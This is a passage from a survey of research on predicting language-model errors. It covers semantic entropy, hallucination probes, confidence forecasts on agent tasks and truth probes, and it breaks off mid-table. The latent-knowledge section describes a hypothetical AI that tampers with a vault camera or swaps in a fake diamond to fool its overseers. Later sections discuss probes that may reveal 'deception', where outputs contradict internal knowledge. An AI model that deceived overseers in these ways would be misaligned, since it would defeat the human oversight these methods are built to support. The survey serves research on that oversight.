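Taking fewer samples makes the count-based entropy estimate too low on average. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the true entropy is 0.33, but two samples give an average estimate of 0.12 because they usually agree. *SENECA* (2026) notes this general bias and proposes a correction for the probability of answers that haven't appeared in the samples.

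Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian estimate. They start with a prior belief about the probabilities of the possible meanings, called a Dirichlet distribution, and update it with each sample. If aⱼ is the number of times meaning j has appeared plus a small constant α, and A is the sum of these values, the expected entropy is

E[H] = ψ(A + 1) − Σ (aⱼ/A) ψ(aⱼ + 1)

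where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function that grows roughly like the logarithm. Suppose there are two possible meanings and α is 1. After two samples that agree, the expected entropy is 0.46, and after ten it is 0.25. Counting gives zero both times, although ten matching answers are much better evidence of certainty than two.

The first refinement sets a minimum probability for each sampled meaning, equal to the total probability of the distinct strings already sampled with that meaning. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95 and there are only two possible meanings, the entropy can't exceed 0.20 nats, so even one sample can be informative. The second refinement addresses the number of possible meanings, which is usually unknown, by averaging over different numbers, weighted by how often each occurred in 200 training prompts from the same dataset. The answers to these prompts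 don't need to be graded.

The system keeps sampling until the variance of the entropy estimate falls below a chosen limit, so it draws more samples for questions whose entropy is hard to estimate.

Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and three models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the standard method to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten. The method helps most when samples are scarce. With a fixed two samples per question, its mean AUROC over the 12 combinations of model and dataset was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for counting. With five samples, it was 0.78, compared with 0.76.

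A better estimate of semantic entropy still misses errors that the model makes consistently, and adaptive sampling may draw the fewest samples for them. If the model gave a wrong answer such as "Sydney" a high probability, the variance would quickly fall below the limit and the system would stop sampling.

Cao and colleagues' multiple-choice method also needs fewer samples, and its scores can measure more than disagreement. With two extra samples, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.915 to 0.933 across seven models, compared with 0.817 to 0.851 for semantic entropy with eight extra samples. But the answer's probability alone scored 0.875 to 0.897, so semantic entropy was a weak baseline here, perhaps because a sampling temperature of 0.5 made the answers less varied.

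The options compare as follows:

| Method | Cost per question in use | Labels or preparation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based semantic entropy | About ten extra answers and entailment checks | None | Text |
| Bayesian estimate with adaptive sampling | About six extra answers and entailment checks | 200 ungraded prompts with sampled answers | Token probabilities |
| Multiple-choice self-assessment | Two to eight extra answers, entailment checks and one more prompt | None | Token probabilities |
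| Semantic entropy probe | One hidden state, no extra answers | Entropy labels for 1,000 to 2,000 questions, no grading | Hidden states |
| Accuracy probe | One hidden state, no extra answers | About 128 to 256 graded answers to similar questions | Hidden states |

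## Long answers, reasoning and agent tasks

Most of the methods so far give one score to one short answer. Suppose a model writes a biography with 40 factual claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. All 40 will be right only 13% of the time. A detector that flags every such biography as containing an error will be correct 87% of the time, but it doesn't show the reader which claims to check. A biography with ten such claims has no errors 60% of the time, so a score for the whole text would partly measure its length.

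Averaging over tokens can hide a local error. If 499 tokens have an entropy of 0.1 and the token that gets a date wrong has an entropy of 0.6, the mean is 0.101.

A model can correct its own mistakes while reasoning, so a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. But a single uncorrected mistake can spoil thousands of tokens of otherwise sound work.

### Invented details in long text

One solution is to score each claim separately, as Farquhar and colleagues did with semantic entropy. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), which also needs only sampled text, represents a passage as a knowledge graph, in which each fact links two things by a relation, such as "sotorasib, targets, KRAS G12C". It is about as good as the leading sampling methods at scoring whole sentences, and it shows which fact in a sentence is doubtful.

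A probe could avoid the sampling, but it would still need the claims to be extracted first. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that extraction has to wait for a complete sentence and rewrites the text, so the claims no longer line up with the model's tokens. They look for invented entities instead, such as names, dates and citations. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can score it while the model is still writing.

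Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts asking for facts, and added about ten times as many prompts on subjects such as famous people, scientific references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each response, searched the web for evidence, and labeled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as invented.

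These labels are noisy. A person who checked the labels on 50 entities agreed with 84% of them. In paraphrased Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If those rates hold and one entity in five is invented, about 44% of the entities the system labels as invented are correct.

The probe gives each token a probability of belonging to an invented entity:

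pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the token's hidden state about 95% of the way through the layers, w and b are learned, and σ is the logistic function. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", only "02" may be wrong, so training every token to match the entity's label would also train the probe to flag "born". The training loss therefore shifts gradually from individual tokens to the highest-scoring token in each entity. Once it has shifted, the loss is low for an invented entity if at least one token scores high, and for a supported entity only if every token scores low.

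A second version is a trained head, which also fine-tunes the model with LoRA. The AUROCs for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 were:

| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe | Trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
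| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The training data included LongFact and TriviaQA prompts but nothing from HealthBench or MATH. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe had a similar lead on long answers. However, token entropy did better than the probe on TriviaQA (0.938 against 0.918), and semantic entropy did slightly better on MATH.

The probe's large lead over the entropy methods on long answers may be somewhat inflated. The same kind of automatic labelling produced both the training and the test labels, so the probe, unlike the entropy methods, could have learned to reproduce the labeller's errors, such as rejecting obscure but real entities that a web search doesn't find. MATH is a better check because its answers are known, but a solution's score there is the highest score of any token in it. Longer solutions have more chances to produce a high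 score, so some of the AUROC could reflect length.

Even the trained head makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, it catches 72% of the invented ones on LongFact. In a response with 45 supported entities and 5 invented ones, it would flag about 4 of the invented entities and 4 or 5 of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold and replacing the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the right answers. They consider this impractical.

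Training on long answers transferred well to short ones, lowering AUROC by less than 0.05 compared with training on short answers. Training on short answers and testing on long ones lowered it by about 0.10. This is unfortunate because short answers take much less work to label.

The detectors also transferred between models. Five trained heads, each in a different open model, were tested on text from the other four models. Their AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than those of the head in the model that wrote the text. So most of the signal is available to any capable model, which agrees with the small own-model advantage in Kadavath and colleagues' crossed experiment. Heads in larger models were better detectors, and text from larger models was harder to check.

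Earlier span-level probes transferred less well. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes to find text that departed from a source the model had been given. The probes were reliable on familiar data and reached 95% of their peak performance by the fourth layer. They generalised poorly to other tasks, and probes trained on errors that people had planted did poorly on errors that models made naturally. The later work used a wider range of prompts, which may explain part of the difference, but the two kinds of probe also detect different things.

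More basically, entity detection can miss errors in how entities are related. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" names a real person and a real city, but the relation between them is wrong. The automatic labeller sometimes handled such cases by marking a whole phrase, which catches more errors but makes it less clear what counts as an entity.

### Intermediate answers in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then try another approach and reach an answer again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer is right. They split the reasoning where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract each attempt's answer and compare it with the correct one. Each probe was a small neural network, often just a linear classifier, that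 took as input the last layer's hidden state at the end of an attempt.

They tested six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. On familiar data, ECE was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason, the results on new data were:

| Probe trained on | MATH: AUROC, ECE | AIME: AUROC, ECE | Logic puzzles: AUROC, ECE |
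|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

The probes ranked answers to AIME's hard competition problems fairly well, but their probabilities were far off. The trivia-trained P(IK) head showed a similar pattern on arithmetic. One likely reason for the poor probabilities on AIME is that 77% of this model's intermediate answers were right on MATH but only 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH would overestimate the chance that an AIME answer is right. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on logic puzzles, where only 44% were right, had an even higher ECE. The AIME test set also had only 30 problems.

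The probes could partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. Their accuracy was about 65% after a tenth of an attempt's paragraphs and about 74% near the end, compared with a peak of 79%. But accuracy is a poor measure here, since calling every MATH answer right would score about 77%. A more serious problem is that these scores pool attempts at many problems, so the probe may partly have recognised easy problems.

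Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model early. Each time the model reached an intermediate answer, the system accepted it if the probe's score exceeded a threshold and otherwise let the reasoning continue. On MATH, a threshold of 0.9 left accuracy unchanged at 88.6% and saved 19% of the tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Stopping after a fixed number of attempts, with similar token use, gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8.

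Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but fail to use this information. The savings show that the models often continue longer than they need to, but not that deciding when to stop requires hidden states, because the comparison left out simpler signals. For example, the same stopping rule could use the token probability of each intermediate answer, which needs no probe. That probability may be too high after a long argument for the answer, but it could still rank the answers by how likely they are to be right.

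They also found that a probe on an ordinary Llama model of the same size did much worse, and suggested that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. But the ordinary model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259.

Other probes score individual steps. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, use a small transformer that reads a frozen model's internal states and estimates how credible each step is. The system can then sample several versions of a step and continue from the one with the highest score. The probe is meant to do the job of a process reward model, a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps, with less compute. The training labels can come from a larger model such as DeepSeek-R1 or from the original model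 itself, so people don't have to grade the steps.

Detecting an error doesn't mean the model can fix it. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) paused models partway through mathematics problems and had them write a question about their reasoning. A probe compared the hidden states before and after the question and predicted how often the model would go on to reach the right answer. If the predicted rate was low, a "teacher", usually another copy of the same model, answered the question, and the model rewrote the doubtful step.

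The probe's Brier score ranged from 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. These scores are hard to interpret because the models were right so often. If 88% of attempts succeed, predicting an 88% chance of success for every attempt would score about 0.11. The interventions gave a clearer result. They damaged right solutions as often as they repaired wrong ones, which makes sense when the teacher is no more capable than the student.

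### Whether longer reasoning improves stated confidence

Reasoning before answering can reduce ECE simply by making more answers right, as in Fang and colleagues' experiments with a step-by-step instruction. There is weaker evidence that it helps a model recognise its failures. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) find that reasoning models become more confident without getting correspondingly better at choosing when to abstain.

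The same pattern appears when models forecast their success on longer tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that on multi-step programming tasks, reasoning models were about as overconfident as other models or more so, and no better at distinguishing successes from failures. They had expected reasoning models to do better because the models' training seemed likely to encourage them to notice and correct mistakes.

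### Forecasting success on agent tasks

An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and sees the result. Its success depends on the whole sequence of actions, so the token probabilities of its last message may predict it poorly. Researchers have mostly asked models to state the probability that they will succeed.

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 single-step Python tasks and asked each model to forecast its chance of success before attempting each one. All the models overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. The researchers turned off reasoning for this test because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning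 before giving its forecast.

In a second experiment, each model was offered nine work contracts, one at a time. It could decline a contract or attempt the task, gaining $1 for success and losing $1 for failure, and it could see the results of its earlier attempts. The model could do half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost no profit.

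Claude improved mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since its ability to rank them didn't get better. A model that accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't makes 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per contract. If the same model is so overconfident that it accepts everything, it gains nothing from its ability to rank tasks. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts, so the losses came from the forecasts.

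The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real software problems. Ten models gave a new forecast after every tool call. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, and only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they would complete, which at first improved their ranking. But they also slowly became confident on tasks they would fail, and the improvement disappeared.

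*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent running on the same model estimated the probability that the attempt would succeed. It could read the code but not run it. It saw only the task and the existing code when forecasting before the attempt, and also saw the proposed fix when forecasting afterwards. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a probability.

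| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished fix didn't clearly improve the forecasts. Those made beforehand ranked tasks slightly better for all three models, but with 100 tasks the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75). Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy but wrong fix, it gave 82%.

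Looking for bugs reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT only became more pessimistic overall, with forecasts falling by 0.12 on failures and 0.11 on successes. Adjusting GPT's ordinary forecasts with a logistic function fitted to graded outcomes reduced ECE to 0.01, but the forecasts still ranked successes against failures poorly. Claude and Gemini lowered their forecasts more on failures than on successes, though neither difference was statistically significant.

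Forecasts made during the work also fell without becoming much more informative. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell by similar amounts on successes and failures. The Sonnet models that became more confident as they worked showed the opposite trend. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so whether confidence rises or falls may depend on the setup. Neither study provides much support for stopping an agent just because its stated confidence has fallen.

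### Training a model to delegate

A model could also learn when to hand a question to a stronger system. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or delegate it. They tested this on mathematics and science questions rather than agent tasks.

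For each question, they sampled five answers from the original model and labelled the question as solvable or not. They compared supervised fine-tuning on these labels with reinforcement learning, which gave the model 1 point for a decision that matched the label and took away 1 for any other. Because training can change what a model is able to solve, they sampled new answers afterwards and judged its decisions against those. They scored decisions with macro F1, which averages performance on the two choices so that always making the same choice scores badly. The results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were:

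| Training | Mathematics: F1, ability kept | Science: F1, ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51, 100% | 0.42, 100% |
| Supervised, label only | 0.41, 13% | 0.31, 21% |
| Supervised, with a stronger model's explanations | 0.64, 96% | 0.64, 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80, 101% | 0.64, 102% |

Training on bare labels nearly destroyed this model's ability to solve problems. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability and led to better decisions in most comparisons, though not on science questions for the largest model. In a separate comparison on mathematics, a probe on the frozen 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.71, and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.85. The trained model usually wrote an explanation before deciding, but it did about as well when it stated its decision first, so the explanation does not seem to account for its advantage over the probe,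 which reads only the question.

The model may decide to attempt a question that it will probably get wrong. A mathematics question counted as solvable if any of five answers was correct. A model that succeeds 13% of the time on a question gets at least one right answer in five attempts about half the time, so the reward favours attempting any question above that level. This rule suits a system that can try several times and check the results. For a single answer, the stricter rule used for science questions, which required at least three right answers out of five, is more appropriate.

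### What outsiders can measure

Companies often withhold the weights of their leading models, and many also withhold token probabilities or the full reasoning. Outsiders then can't use probes or check hidden intermediate answers. They can still prompt a model for a forecast, as Kaddour and colleagues did, because this requires no other access. The three models they tested now have successors, so the exact levels of overconfidence may have changed.

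Measuring agreement between repeated answers also requires only their text. On mathematics questions, agreement among five answers gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a macro F1 of 0.78, almost as good as the 0.80 from reinforcement learning. Semantic entropy scored 0.75. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, but this method requires access to token probabilities. Repeated sampling is less attractive for agents because a SWE-bench Pro attempt can take about 15 minutes, so ten attempts could take two and a half hours of running time.

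Another option is to run a closed model's text through an open model that has a trained detector. Obeso and colleagues found that detection transfers between models, which suggests that this could work for invented names and dates, though the text must be processed a second time. But they tested only text from open models, and even among these, text from larger models was harder to check. An open model may lack the information needed to detect a frontier model's mistakes.

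Anyone who can grade outcomes can record a model's forecasts and recalibrate them, as the logistic adjustment did for GPT-5.2-Codex. The recalibrated forecasts can estimate how many tasks in a batch will fail, but with an AUROC near 0.58, they are of little use for choosing which fixes a person should review.

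## How error prediction and truth probing came together

Calibration researchers studied how often a model is right and whether its probabilities match that rate. This requires graded answers, which are easy to get for trivia or school mathematics. Other researchers started with questions that people can't grade, and studied how to elicit what a model has learned when its answers can't be trusted.

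### The latent-knowledge problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out the plan whose predicted footage people like best. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage accurately, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computations, even though people watching the footage couldn't see it.

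One remedy is to add a second head, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on situations they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would get a perfect score on those. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters. If the training labels contain human mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

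The latent-knowledge report's reporter resembles the P(IK) head, but it has to work on questions whose answers nobody can grade, whereas P(IK) learns from graded answers. Kadavath and colleagues cited the report as related but separate work, and used "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge and related ideas.

### A truth probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned the theoretical problem into an experiment on existing models. Their method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called contrast-consistent search or CCS, has four steps:

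1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the hidden state at the end of each text. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the two groups no longer differ just because of the last word.
3. Use a linear function followed by the logistic function to turn each state into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.
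4. Choose the linear function that minimises the average loss over all the questions.

The loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. But it is also zero if every probability is 0.5. The second term penalises this because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The final estimate of the probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

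CCS is trained without correct answers. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can sort texts into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues labeled the groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested six models on ten datasets, including movie reviews, topic classification, reading comprehension and common sense. The averages leave out one model because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own outputs were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a logistic regression trained on labelled hidden states reached 83.7%. Most of CCS's advantage over the outputs came from T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. The other four models gained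 less than two points on average.

Burns and colleagues came closest to testing the latent-knowledge problem when they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to make the model continue with wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from imitating falsehoods. The result therefore isn't clear evidence that CCS found knowledge behind false answers. When CCS used hidden states from the part of the model that generates the answer, its accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues didn't test a model that was actively lying.

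### Why consistency isn't enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised the main objections in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Sebastian Farquhar also led the *Nature* work on semantic entropy. They first prove that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question instead of truth. For example, a probe could assign p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions that mention an animal, and the reverse to questions that don't. Every pair would be perfectly consistent and confident, so the loss would be zero, but the probe would have learned only to detect whether a question mentions an animal.

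The theorem does not establish whether a linear probe on a real model would learn such a property. To test this, the researchers used pairs of texts based on movie reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to both texts in each pair. Unsupervised methods identified the review's sentiment well on the original prompts, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance level, 50%, when the words were added. Two simpler methods, one based on principal components and one on clustering, identified the added word with high accuracy. CCS identified it perfectly in a substantial share of its 50 random starts.

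In a more realistic version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the last word matched the one in the sentence about Alice, so this result doesn't show that they found a representation of her beliefs. Another experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion out of the test text. Its worked examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On questions about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right one.

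The consistency condition also seems unlikely to contribute much. In the original experiments, taking the first principal component of the differences between paired states scored 70.1%, just over a point below CCS, even though this method ignores consistency. Most of CCS's performance seems to come from writing the paired texts.

These experiments show that an unsupervised search can't reliably pick out truth when another feature is more prominent. They don't show that the models lacked information about the right answers, since a logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect the problem to persist even with more consistency conditions, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. Labels would rule out most of these alternatives, but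 where the labellers can be fooled, the probe could still learn the human simulator, which predicts what people would believe instead of what is true.

### Training on true and false statements

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 statements, labelled true or false, about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They ran each statement through a language model and trained a small neural network to classify it as true or false from the model's hidden state. They trained this classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't rely on facts about one topic.

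For OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the classifier's average accuracy was 71% at the best of the five layers tested. Prompting the same model with labelled examples gave 54%, and comparing the probabilities it gave a statement after "It is true that" and "It is false that" gave 56%. The classifier's accuracy varied widely by topic. It was 81% on cities and companies, but only 61% on animals and 62% on chemical elements. On Llama 2 7B, the other model tested, average accuracy was 83%.

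In "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model needs some internal record of whether a statement is true, because its truth affects what text is likely to follow. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people once believed this. One reason they give for why a model with such a record still writes falsehoods is that it can't take back a token. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it is hard to finish the sentence truthfully, and GPT-4 finished it incorrectly with "dwarf planet in our solar system". This is a good explanation, but it doesn't involve lying, despite the paper's title.

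Levinstein and Herrmann later found that the classifier, which was trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is not 34" is true, but it pairs hydrogen with the wrong number, just as the false version without "not" does. A classifier that had learned to detect mismatched terms would do well on the original dataset and fail on this sentence.

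### Comparing a probe with the model's output

Truth probes were often slightly more accurate than the answers the same models gave, and several researchers suggested that the models were in some sense deceiving their users. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Cognitive Dissonance* with the tools of calibration research. They used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true or false claims (CREAK). The output was whichever answer the model gave the higher probability. The probe was a linear classifier on the final hidden state, trained on question-and-answer pairs labelled right or wrong. The percentages of right answers were:

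| Dataset | GPT2-XL: output, probe | GPT-J: output, probe | GPT-J: combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8, 62.9 | 61.8, 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 76.1, 78.8 | 84.1, 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 51.1, 63.5 | 50.4, 71.0 | 71.3 |

A difference in average accuracy doesn't show how two methods compare on individual questions. On SciQ, GPT-J's probe was 4.5 points more accurate than its output. The probe alone could have been right on 4.5% of the questions and the output alone on none, or the probe alone on 10% and the output alone on 5.5%.

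Liu and colleagues therefore sorted the disagreements by how confident the output and the probe were. They call a disagreement "deception" when the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, though they don't claim any intent. They call it "confabulation" when the output is confidently wrong but the probe is uncertain, although their definition doesn't involve resampling. "Heterogeneity" means that the probe is better on some questions and the output on others.

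Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ but common on CREAK, where the outputs were barely better than guessing and the probe also made many mistakes. The researchers think a better prompt would probably change the CREAK results substantially. On SciQ, a weighted average of the output and probe probabilities beat the probe alone. With only two possible answers, the average can correct a probe's mistake only when the output is right, so the output must have been right on some questions that the probe got wrong.

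The probe was also much better calibrated than the output on BoolQ and CREAK. But it had been trained on labelled examples of the same kind of question, while the model answered without seeing any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and fell short of it by 1.7 on BoolQ. So for GPT2-XL, the probe's advantage on SciQ and CREAK isn't evidence that the model had knowledge that training couldn't bring out in its answers.

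### Probing the answer a model actually gave

Those probes judged statements or answers supplied to the model. Orgad and colleagues trained theirs on answers the models wrote themselves, which made truth probing directly comparable with error prediction. They used ten datasets and four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They let each model answer freely, then trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's hidden states whether each answer was correct.

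Their main improvement was to read the probe at a better place. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right, but earlier probes usually read the last token of the response or of the question. They had a language model find the exact answer tokens instead. The AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models were:

| Signal | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: mathematics | Llama 3: trivia | Llama 3: mathematics |
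|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Logits benefited from the better location too. On Mistral's trivia answers, the lowest logit in the whole response scored only 0.63.

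The probes transferred poorly, however. When the researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, it rarely beat the lowest logit, which needs no training. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general truth signal because the researchers had replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. A probe that ranked answers backwards therefore also counted as having transferred.

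They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one. Burns and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion because CCS often did as well on a new dataset as on the one it was trained on. The later test is stricter because the probe must provide information beyond what the output provides on the new task. But poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared signal. A probe trained on one dataset will use whatever cues help there, and those cues may obscure a signal that would work elsewhere.

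The same hidden states could also predict how the model's answers would vary. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns in them. Across the four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Probes can thus detect guessing fairly well, but they are much worse at detecting a mistake that the model keeps repeating.

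In a final experiment, using the probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question made Mistral more accurate on all three tasks tested. On trivia, it hardly helped when the model was usually right, but accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where right answers were rarer than wrong ones or about as common. The researchers interpreted this as a disconnect between what the model encodes and what it outputs.

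Those gains are large partly because of how the groups were chosen. Majority voting is bound to fail on questions selected because one wrong answer dominates, so almost any other rule will look good on them. The probe was also compared only with greedy decoding, random choice and majority voting. Picking the answer with the highest token probability or P(True) might have achieved some of the same gain without a probe.

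### Three targets

These studies and the earlier work on uncertainty predict three things that are easy to confuse:

| | Truth of a statement | Correctness of the model's own answer | Variability of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a score | Any statement | One answer from the model | A question |
| Source of training labels | True and false statements that people compiled | Comparison with a reference answer | Comparison of repeated answers with each other |
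| Must the labeller know the truth? | Yes, except in an unsupervised search | Yes | No |
| Example | Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | Orgad and colleagues' probe | Semantic entropy probe |

The first two targets in the table have much in common. Kadavath and colleagues note that a model in their setup cannot distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens it was given. If the preceding text is the same, the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false and produces the same hidden state whether the model or a person wrote it. A truth probe and an accuracy probe therefore differ only in their training examples.

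To see when the targets separate, we need a further distinction between what is true and what the model treats as true, meaning the information it relies on when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to say something else. The table gives five cases:

| Case | Is the answer true? | Does the model treat it as true? | Does it change on resampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact: Canberra is Australia's capital | Yes | Yes | No |
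| Guess at an unknown birthday | Almost never | No | Yes |
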